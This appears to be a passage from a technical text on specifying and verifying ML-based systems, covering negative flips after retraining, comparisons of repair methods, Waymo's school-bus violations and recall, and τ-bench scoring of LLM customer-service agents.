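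Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that the system needs coordinated changes at several levels, not just more data. Their numbers don't support this very well. The 8% they attribute to changes across levels comes from M4 alone, and they report no test of M2 and M4 together. According to their figures, M2 alone removed the failures with children in both clear weather and fog. They mention that failures linked to clothing and adverse weather remained after fine-tuning, but they give no counts. The weather failures are also hard to reconcile with 100% success in fog.

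They point out that the experiments had no baseline process, so the results don't separate the effect of REAL from that of the repair techniques. A team that didn't use obstacle analysis might also have noticed that the car hit children and fine-tuned the detector on pictures of children.

Another gap in the tests of M2 is that its main result comes from scenarios in which the old system had failed, so it can show improvements but not regressions. The paper doesn't report whether the fine-tuned detector still recognised the adults that the old one had found.

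### New mistakes after retraining

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test inputs that are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured this rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
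|---|---|---|---|
| Same network design and data, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Larger network, same data | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Same network design, twice as many images | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |

The first update changed only the random elements of training. The error rate stayed almost the same, but the new model misclassified about 64 images in every 1,000 that the old model had classified correctly, and corrected about as many others. The second update, a model change, corrected about 93 mistakes per 1,000 images and introduced about 49, so the error rate fell by about 44 per 1,000. The third, a data change, had a similar pattern.

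A pedestrian detector should have fewer negative flips than these classifiers. The negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, so if the new detector misses 1% of pedestrians, at most 1% can be pedestrians that the old model detected. But the test team can no longer rely on runs from before retraining. If the car stopped for a particular pedestrian in one of those runs, D(θ), S ⊨ R may have been true for that θ, but this doesn't imply D(θ), S′ ⊨ R for the retrained system S′.

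Yan and colleagues also found negative flips after fine-tuning, so starting from the old weights, as in M2, doesn't prevent them. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes high negative flip rates even when developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the old and new data together. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), the new mistakes can include images that the old model classified with high confidence.

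With detectors, fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new test set doesn't measure. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, fine-tuned four kinds of detector for narrow tasks. They checked 21,861 objects from categories that the new tasks didn't include, and counted an object as covered if one of the detector's 300 highest-ranked boxes overlapped it enough. Accuracy on the new tasks rose, but coverage of the other objects fell for all four detectors. OWLv2 was the worst affected, with coverage falling from 98% to 78% under a loose standard of overlap and from 90% to 38% under a stricter one.

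Two ways of fine-tuning reached the same accuracy on the new task, but their coverage of other objects differed by more than 11 percentage points. A test set for the new task contains none of those objects, so no score calculated from it can show the difference.

The loss in M2 may be much smaller, because a child is still a pedestrian and the team didn't necessarily remove any categories. A detector that gets worse at finding dogs doesn't violate a requirement about pedestrians. But the same process could make the detector worse at finding adults, wheelchair users or people on crutches, and the car has to stop for them.

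Some evidence points the other way. Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, fine-tuned a small YOLOv8 detector on six kinds of fruit. It kept its score of 0.367 on COCO, its original training collection, no matter how many layers they allowed to change. But they kept the original output layers for COCO alongside the new ones for fruit. A detector with only one set of output layers lacks this protection once those layers have changed. The score also stayed the same to three decimal places although many of the weights beneath the output layers had changed. This is surprising, and it would be worth checking whether the COCO predictions passed through the changed weights.

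Developers can reduce the number of new mistakes an update introduces. Yan and colleagues added a penalty during training for departing from the old model's output, with six times the weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Bui and colleagues blended the weights after fine-tuning, taking a quarter from the original detector and three quarters from the fine-tuned one. This restored some coverage in every case they tried and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points. Neither method removes all the new mistakes, so the team still has to look for them.

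### Comparisons of repair methods

The work on M1 to M5 covered only a few repairs to one system. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 published methods on five image classifiers. Six methods adjust the whole model, four of them mainly by adding or selecting training data. Two concentrate on particular layers or attach a patch to the network. The other eight look for the neurons responsible for a mistake and change their weights.

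| What the method adjusts | Mistakes corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

The first column gives percentages of the old model's mistakes, while the last gives percentages of all test images. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. Correcting 14.82% of its 100 mistakes fixes about 15 images, but a negative flip rate of 1.94% means that about 19 images it used to get right are now wrong. A repair can therefore do well on the failures it was designed for and leave the classifier no better overall. There were only 11 cases out of 63 in which a method corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods.

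More aggressive methods generally corrected more mistakes but also introduced more. Editable Training corrected 36.49% of the mistakes but introduced new errors on 12.39% of the test images, while GenMuNN did very little of either. No method was best on all four of accuracy, fairness, robustness and negative flips. HUDD, which retrains on images that resemble typical failures, was among the best at raising accuracy, but in every test it made the classifiers easier to fool with small hostile changes to the images.

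Results on small networks may not carry over to large ones. A method called Apricot corrected more than 70% of the mistakes made by an eight-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, but only 2.62% of those made by a much larger network. On the largest network in the study, it lowered accuracy by more than ten percent. All five models were image classifiers, so the study doesn't establish which method would work best on a pedestrian detector.

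A company may want a repair that breaks nothing. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to achieve this at Fujitsu with a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes. They searched for new values for a small number of weights that would correct certain failures without causing any negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong. They ran the search ten times with each of 66 settings. Some settings caused no new mistakes on the images they wanted to improve, but then the search usually corrected very few, sometimes one or none. With partly hidden cars, they kept the overall accuracy from falling but could not prevent every negative flip. They also warn that nobody can guarantee that a repair will cause no new mistakes on images that the search has not used.

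Time and data also affect the choice. *RepTran* (2026) recommends full retraining for overall improvement when both are plentiful, and targeted repair for controlled improvements when they are not. In the comparison by You and colleagues, one layer method took 49 seconds on a classifier that took Apricot more than nine days. *PRUNE* (2025) adds that the randomness of retraining makes its reliability hard to prove.

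### Why data and model changes are separate routes

Data changes and model changes both replace f with f′, so they are the same route when checking the result. Whether D(θ), S′ ⊨ R holds depends on what f′ does, not on how the team obtained it, so a tester has no reason to treat two detectors with identical outputs differently.

But a team that has to choose a repair doesn't have f′ yet. If the training data contain hardly any children, a larger network has little more to learn from than a small one. If the data contain plenty of children but the network shrinks each image until a distant child is only a few pixels tall, more pictures won't help much. M1 and M2 illustrate the difference, since M1 changed the network and kept the data, while M2 kept the network and changed the data. Only M2 stopped the collisions with children. (The comparison isn't quite clean, because M2 also introduced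 the simulator's graphics.)

The three routes also differ in who can use them and in how much evidence survives.

| | Data change | Model change | System architecture change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause it treats | Situations are missing or rare in the training data | The data are adequate, but the network, objective or threshold is not | The model makes errors that something around it can catch or soften |
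| Who can make it | A team that has labelled examples and can retrain the model | A team with access to the weights or the training code; for a threshold, access to the confidence is enough | The engineers who build the system, even if a supplier owns the model |
| Evidence to renew | Review of the data, tests of the model, tests of the system | Tests of the model and of the system | Tests of the system |
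| Typical new failures | Mistakes on cases the old model got right | The same, and also slower output or more false alarms | Unnecessary braking, delays, failures of the added parts |

A carmaker that buys a finished detector from a supplier may have no access to the training data or the weights. It can still build M4 if the detector outputs a confidence score. It can also ask the supplier for a data change, but it must describe the failures well enough for the supplier to collect the right images.

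The evidence also depends on where other parts of the system use the model. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) restates an older finding that the effects of retraining one component are hard to bound, partly because other components may have unrecorded dependencies on its output. In the braking system, the controller relies on the detector's confidence. If the team added M4 and later fine-tuned the detector, 30% confidence might no longer mean what it did when the engineers chose that threshold.

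Run-time guards that read a model's internal values are especially vulnerable to changes in the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested such monitors, including some for private information, in 216 combinations with updated models. In 111 combinations, the monitor had deteriorated enough to need repair, and every one could be repaired by realigning it with the new model, without new labelled examples. This takes little effort, but somebody has to know that the monitor needs it. TaxiNet's guard uses rules about particular nodes, so its developers would have to check those rules after every retraining.

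A change to the system architecture leaves f the same, so the detector's test results on individual images still hold. They become somewhat less relevant, however, because in the closed loop a car that slows down earlier takes different pictures afterwards, perhaps from farther away or for longer. The detector's average success rate on the images it receives can therefore change, even though its output for any given image does not.

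Teams can combine a change to the system architecture with a change to the data or model. For example, You et al. suggest keeping the old model alongside the repaired one and averaging their confidences. After any repair, the engineers have to search the domain again, including the settings where the system used to work. Bennaceur et al. acknowledge that this cycle may never end, since a change at one level can cause a violation at another. They leave the conditions under which it ends to future research.

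### Revising the requirement or the domain

M5 made no measured change to how the car behaves. Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish two revisions that leave S the same. One changes what counts as success by replacing the requirement with R′, so that the engineers claim D′, S ⊨ R′, where D′ is the domain in which the failure occurred. The other changes which situations count by replacing the domain assumptions with D″, and the claim becomes D″, S ⊨ R. After either revision, the car behaves as it did before in every situation.

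A team could abuse this by adding to D the assumption that no children cross the road. All collisions with children would then count as spurious, although the car would be just as dangerous.

A revision can also be the right response. In thick enough fog, no camera can detect a pedestrian in time, and retraining won't change that. The engineers then have good reason to limit the domain to a stated minimum visibility, but either the car or the driver has to avoid relying on the system outside that limit. If the car does this, it needs a way to measure visibility and a safe response when visibility is too low, which means changing the system architecture. If the driver does it, the engineers are adding an assumption about drivers to D and should check whether drivers behave that way.

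A rule that the detector must answer within a certain time describes the machine, so it belongs in S, even if engineers call it a requirement on the detector. The guarantee in M5 that the car brakes gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% also describes the machine and belongs in S. The car could keep this guarantee and still hit a child, as it presumably did in the two failed runs of M4. If the engineers replaced R with the guarantee, those two collisions would no longer be violations.

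Stakeholders might instead accept a probabilistic requirement, such as avoiding a collision in at least 90% of encounters with children like those tested. M4 avoided a collision in 92% of its 25 runs, but the true rate could be as low as 74%, so these runs are too few to confirm that it meets even this weak target. People on the road, as well as engineers, should help decide whether one collision in ten encounters is acceptable.

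Revisions can make a claim harder to satisfy. If the stakeholders added to R a limit on unnecessary braking, M4 might fail the new requirement even though it satisfied the old one better than the original system did.

Revising R or D doesn't change the system, so the recordings of old runs remain valid. The team has to work out the verdicts on those runs again, though, because they may change. It can do this without new simulations if it recorded what the new wording refers to, such as the visibility in metres. It should also keep the old wording and verdicts, so that a reader can tell whether a failure disappeared because the car improved or because the claim changed. For M5, the paper gives no values for the visibility limits or the thresholds, and no stakeholders have agreed to any.

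## Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses: a requirement violated on public roads

A driverless car has to meet requirements set by traffic law as well as those its developers choose. In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped school bus that is showing its stop signals must stop and remain stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the 2025–26 school year, cameras on school buses repeatedly filmed its cars breaking this rule.

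### From one bus in Atlanta to a recall

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm from its left side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator on board approached such a bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side.

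The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been others.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from Austin's school district to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

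Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, which is a manufacturer's formal report to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all 3,067 affected cars and could change their software itself, so it had finished the remedy on 17 November, three weeks before it filed. By filing, Waymo in effect claimed publicly that a new specification S′ had removed a defect in S.

### Why a waiting car drove on

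Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to two parts of the driving software. One is a feature that keeps the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. The other is the method for predicting what other road users intend to do, which Waymo changed in a release dated 20 August 2025 that it installed widely in mid-September. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

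In these cases, the car had recognised the bus well enough to yield to it. The fault lay in the part of S that ranks competing aims, which let the aim of keeping out of the way override the duty to remain stopped. The new predictions exposed this weakness. As with retraining, a change to one component caused a failure through another component that relied on its output.

The recall report doesn't specify whether the prediction method is a trained model, so it doesn't establish that a learned component was responsible. The remedy stops the car from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and it may not have changed the prediction method. If that method is a trained model and stayed the same, the remedy is a change to the system architecture. The release also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo doesn't describe.

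Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district alone had counted 19 violations, at least seven of which are not among the 12. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. That period begins three months before the faulty release.

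The recall therefore describes one obstacle to stopping for school buses, and there were probably others. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a news report from December 2025, Waymo said that the car in Atlanta could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. The Austin district's head of transport told School Transportation News, in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, that some cars had not stopped before passing. A remedy that keeps stopped cars waiting would not fix that failure.

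### The law as R, and the operational design domain

The requirement applies in every case. The law sets no acceptable success rate, so a driver who stops for 999 buses and passes the thousandth has broken it once. It also applies whether or not anyone is hurt. Waymo reported that none of these incidents involved a collision, which is relevant to how dangerous they were but not to whether R was met.

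These failures count against Waymo's claim only if they happened within the operational design domain (ODD). In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the ODD in each area and whether each car had been inside it. The public evidence strongly suggests that they were inside it. Waymo called the behaviour a defect and didn't argue that the cars had been somewhere they were not meant to drive. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The ODD plainly includes stopped school buses, so these failures are valid violations.

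In its letter, NHTSA also asks about driving that the law doesn't forbid, such as passing a bus just as the stop arm begins to extend. This is sensible in an investigation, because near misses can reveal a weakness before it leads to a violation.

### Violations during and after the update

According to the recall report, installation of the software update began on 5 November 2025 and took until 17 November, although Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 violations to between 19 August and 14 November, so all of them happened before the installation was complete. Critics and news reports have nevertheless often treated every violation after 5 November as evidence that the update failed.

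| Period | Software on the cars | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November | Not yet updated | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November | Some updated, some not | 5 |
| 18 November to 23 January | Updated | About 5 |

The five violations in the middle row justified the district's complaint that Waymo's assurance was premature. But they are weak evidence about the update itself, because the cars may still have been running the old software.

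The later violations are stronger evidence. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. More violations followed in December and January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the total at at least two dozen by 23 January. Other outlets gave 22 or 23 around that time, so the last row of the table is approximate.

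Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. If schools were open for about six weeks of the last period, violations in Austin fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.8. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in six even if the underlying rate had not changed.

*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met with the district in December about "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". School Transportation News describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses, and says that violations continued after it. Waymo said only that it was reviewing what it had learned. It may have used the recordings to retrain a detector, which would be a data change, or only for testing. Either way, the session suggests that Waymo had doubts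 about how well its cars recognised the buses' lights, a problem the recall report doesn't mention.

### A remote agent's wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary findings of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe an incident that the defect behind the recall doesn't explain.

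At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The weather was clear and the road dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistance agent, a person who advises cars from a distance, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

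If engineers treat the agent as part of the world, then D included the false assumption that agents answer correctly. They could instead treat the agent as part of the system, in which case the fault was in S. NHTSA's letter is closer to the second view, since it defines the system as including related systems "on or off the vehicle". That view is also more useful, because Waymo designs the prompt and decides what the car does with the answer.

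Asking a person is a reasonable precaution when the software is unsure, but here the car was already behaving correctly when it asked. A wrong "no" is also more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children instead of making it wait for a bus that isn't loading. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "no", or keep the car stationary while its sensors detect an extended stop arm. The preliminary findings don't include what the agent could see or why the answer was wrong. The NTSB expected to need 12 to 14 months, which would put its final report in early 2027.

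### The regulator's second look

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the filing that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential, and opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

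A majority of the incidents could have happened after the remedy even if it sharply reduced their rate, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the end of the installation and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 21 in the following 50 weeks. Most would then have happened after the remedy, although the weekly rate had fallen by about 80%. Without the counts, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell whether the true figures look like this.

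The rate matters a great deal for safety, but a single violation by an updated car refutes the universal claim that the new system always stops for school buses. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that Waymo fixed the defect in its recall report, because the later violations may have other causes, as the one on East Oltorf Street did. Fixing the reported defect is much easier than meeting R, and a manufacturer can do so while its cars still pass stopped school buses.

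Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Citations cover only the violations that somebody recorded and pursued. Austin's buses all carry cameras, so a lack of citations there during term would be good evidence of improvement. It would be weaker evidence in a district without cameras, and no evidence during the summer holidays.

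### Keeping the cars away at school hours

In a letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would comply with the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's demand. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," Sneed said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The Atlanta district made a similar request.

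The district was asking for a smaller domain. NHTSA's definition of an ODD explicitly includes time-of-day restrictions, so this is an ordinary way to limit one. The software would be no better at dealing with school buses, but the cars would rarely meet any. The argument that they would then satisfy R needs two statements:

- No Waymo car drives in the district during the restricted hours.
- No school bus stops to load or unload students outside those hours.

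The first belongs in S, although it looks like a domain assumption. Domain assumptions are supposed to hold whatever the machine does, and this one depends entirely on what Waymo's cars do. Writing it into D would not keep any car off the road. S must require the system to detect that the boundary is approaching, act early enough, and have somewhere safe to go.

The boundary is a time of day, so a clock can detect it far more reliably than a sensor can judge the thickness of fog. Enforcing it takes more planning, because Waymo would have to stop accepting trips well before 3 p.m., find parking for the cars, and decide what to do with a passenger who is stuck in traffic just before the cutoff. A late car could still meet a school bus, so its software would have to handle buses properly.

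The second statement does belong in D, but it is only roughly true. Buses also take students on trips in the middle of the day, and schools sometimes close early, so the restriction would greatly reduce violations but not rule them out. It would also take the cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day. Waymo would lose less business if it avoided only the streets with bus stops at those times. But it would then need up-to-date routes from the district, and the map would be wrong whenever a bus took a detour.

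Waymo has accepted a domain restriction in another case. In 2026, it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had dealt with the causes, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. Waymo assigns the trips and plans the routes, so it can enforce such a limit without relying on a driver to remember it.

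Another recall shows why detecting a boundary isn't enough. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Anyone who had put "the car does not enter deep water" into D would have relied on behaviour that S did not provide.

### Crash rates and the school-bus law

Waymo answers criticism largely by comparing its cars with human drivers. In December 2025, a spokesperson told CBS News that its cars had a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. By November 2026, the company was claiming 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, a page on the news aggregator Head Topics.

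Even if these figures are right, they concern a different R, which is that the fleet cause fewer injuries than human drivers would over the same distance. That requirement is probabilistic and covers all driving, and good results in one place can make up for bad ones in another. The school bus requirement is that a car stop and remain stopped at every school bus with its signals on. A car that passes such a bus without hitting anyone violates this requirement but adds nothing to the crash count, so a fleet could do this every day and keep an excellent crash record. Conversely, a fleet that stopped for every bus might still crash often elsewhere.

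Peña said that Waymo was confident its safety performance around school buses specifically was "superior to human drivers". School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes in Austin, presumably per year and nearly all by human drivers. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would have made about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of the total. Before the update, they were therefore better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than about 0.8% of all encounters with stopped school buses in the city. Waymo's statements don't include that share. NHTSA has asked how often each Waymo vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus, but calculating the share would also require the total for all vehicles in the city.

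The district compares Waymo with individual drivers instead. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the district says that 98% of drivers who receive a citation don't receive another. Waymo's fleet is in some ways like a single driver because its cars share software, and it had about two dozen violations in five months. The comparison is a little unfair, because a whole fleet meets more buses than any human driver does. It still shows a real difference, because a fine can change how a person drives afterward, whereas Waymo's cars will repeat a mistake until engineers find its cause and change the software.

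The crash figures do support an argument against the restriction at school hours. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, and its passengers would otherwise travel in cars driven by people, keeping the fleet off the road for eight hours a day could lead to more injuries overall. Judging this requires knowing how many passengers would drive or take a taxi instead, and how dangerous the illegal passes are. A few dozen passes without a collision are too few to show that the danger is small.

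Stakeholders could decide that the overall benefit justifies some illegal passes, but that would mean replacing R, which a company can't do when R is set by law. Until legislators change the law, Waymo has to meet both requirements.

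## Customer-service agents under a written policy: satisfaction with a language model

Waymo could replace the software on all its cars in under two weeks, but a company whose customer service runs on another firm's language model usually can't change the model, and the supplier may replace it. Many such companies use agents, programs in which the model writes the replies and decides when to use a tool, such as a function that cancels a flight.

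*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test for these agents, built at Sierra, a company that sells them. One part of the test simulates an online shop and the other an airline. The airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and a written policy on bookings, baggage and refunds. The agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse, but it can offer to cancel the flight and book another.

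### The agent's requirement, domain and specification

The three terms of D, S ⊨ R look like this for the airline:

- R: each conversation leaves the database in the state that the customer's wishes and the policy allow, the customer receives the information they asked for, and the agent breaks no rule of the policy on the way.
- D: the database matches the real bookings, the tools work as documented, and customers know what they want and give correct details.
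- S: the model, the prompt, the code of the tools, and any checks around the model.

Obeying the policy is part of R, while the copy of its text in the prompt is part of S. If an engineer deletes that copy, the agent still has to obey the rules. Yao and colleagues tried deleting it with gpt-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time. The success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so the model did most of what the shop required without being told.

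The tools' code also enforces some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Anyone who can read a few lines of Python can check that this rule holds for every conversation. The number of free bags depends on the customer's membership level and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so whether the agent follows that rule depends on the model.

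The assumptions in D can fail here too. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, gives some agents faulty tools, including one that makes a change and then reports a timeout. An agent that trusts the report may make the same booking twice. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) adds a telecom company whose customers have to change settings on their own phones. D then has to include the assumption that customers follow the agent's instructions.

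### How the test scores a run

A run scores 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information and the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would produce. Otherwise, it scores 0.

In one of the shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for their cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to the right card, and if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

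This works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running every shop task more than 40 times with one model and examining the tasks it rarely or never solved.

The score does not cover all of R. Under the airline policy, quoted in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), the agent must list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. An agent that skips this step but makes the right change still gets a full score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

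Later tests have the same gap. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses the same airline tasks and has a language model judge whether the agent complied with the policy, but does not count that judgement in the score. Other researchers check the agent's conduct separately. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) audits what an agent did and what it told the customer about the policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks, among other things, whether the agent verified the customer's identity and whether it made exceptions in response to emotional appeals.

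### Repeated attempts and pass^k

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so one successful run doesn't establish that the next will succeed. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at a task, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is

0.9⁸ = 43%

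The more familiar measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here it would be 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100%. That measure suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works, but not an airline, which can't make several attempts at cancelling a customer's flight and keep the best one.

If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For k = 8 and nine successes in ten runs, nine of the 45 ways to choose eight runs exclude the failure, so the estimate is 20%. Ten successes would give 100%. If the success rate is 90%, the estimate averages 43% over all possible outcomes of ten runs.

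Agents with the same average over tasks can behave very differently. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both have a pass^1 of 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second is also easier to repair, because its failures all have the same source.

In the original tests, gpt-4o succeeded in 61.2% of its attempts at the retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the model's pass^8 would have been 2%. Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%, so the model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

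As k grows, tasks that the agent sometimes fails contribute less and less to pass^k, until only the tasks it never fails count. For large k, pass^k therefore approaches universal satisfaction, though only for the test's tasks and simulated customers. A company that wants to know what share of its customers the agent serves correctly needs pass^1, measured on tasks that resemble those customers' requests.

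### Results since 2024 and faults in the tasks

The best model in 2024, gpt-4o, solved 35.2% of the airline tasks. Later models have done much better. The highest accuracy on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* is 80.0%, for GPT-5.1, though the list includes newer models. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, an announcement from March 2026, gives about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer.

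Consistency is still a problem. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, ran an agent based on GPT 5.4 four times on each task:

| Tasks | One attempt succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| Shop | 80.0% | 59.6% |
| Telecom | 38.4% | 19.3% |

These rates are well below Sierra's 85%, perhaps because the model settings differed, so they may not be the best a 2026 model can do. But other tests show the same pattern. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents change data in software products, Kimi-K3 solved 87.62% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.82% all three times.

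Scores fall again on harder tasks. Sierra's newest domain is a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the tasks there, and only 40% when the testers gave it the right documents.

Errors in the test caused some of the failures. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a university leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. In some, the answer key contradicts the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that meets R fails the task. Others are ambiguous, or impossible because they involve past dates. None of the 13 agents on the page scores above 58.8% on all 50 tasks, but the top agent on Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores 83.1% on the other 26.

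The second version of the test also had wrong airline answers, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model developer's report. Sierra has since included corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in τ³-bench. Scores from different years may therefore reflect different answer keys as well as different models. The model that simulates the customer has also changed, from a version of GPT-4 in the original test to GPT-4.1 in several later studies.

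### What prompts leave unsaid

The shop tasks that gpt-4o solved without the policy raise the question of how far a company can rely on a model to do things nobody has asked for. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied this with three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products.

The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each task from published prompts, from a language model's list of possible failures, and from mistakes in actual outputs. They kept a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. Each prompt included ten of the 20 requirements, rotated so that each appeared equally often. Small programs or a language model checked the outputs against all 20. The language model agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

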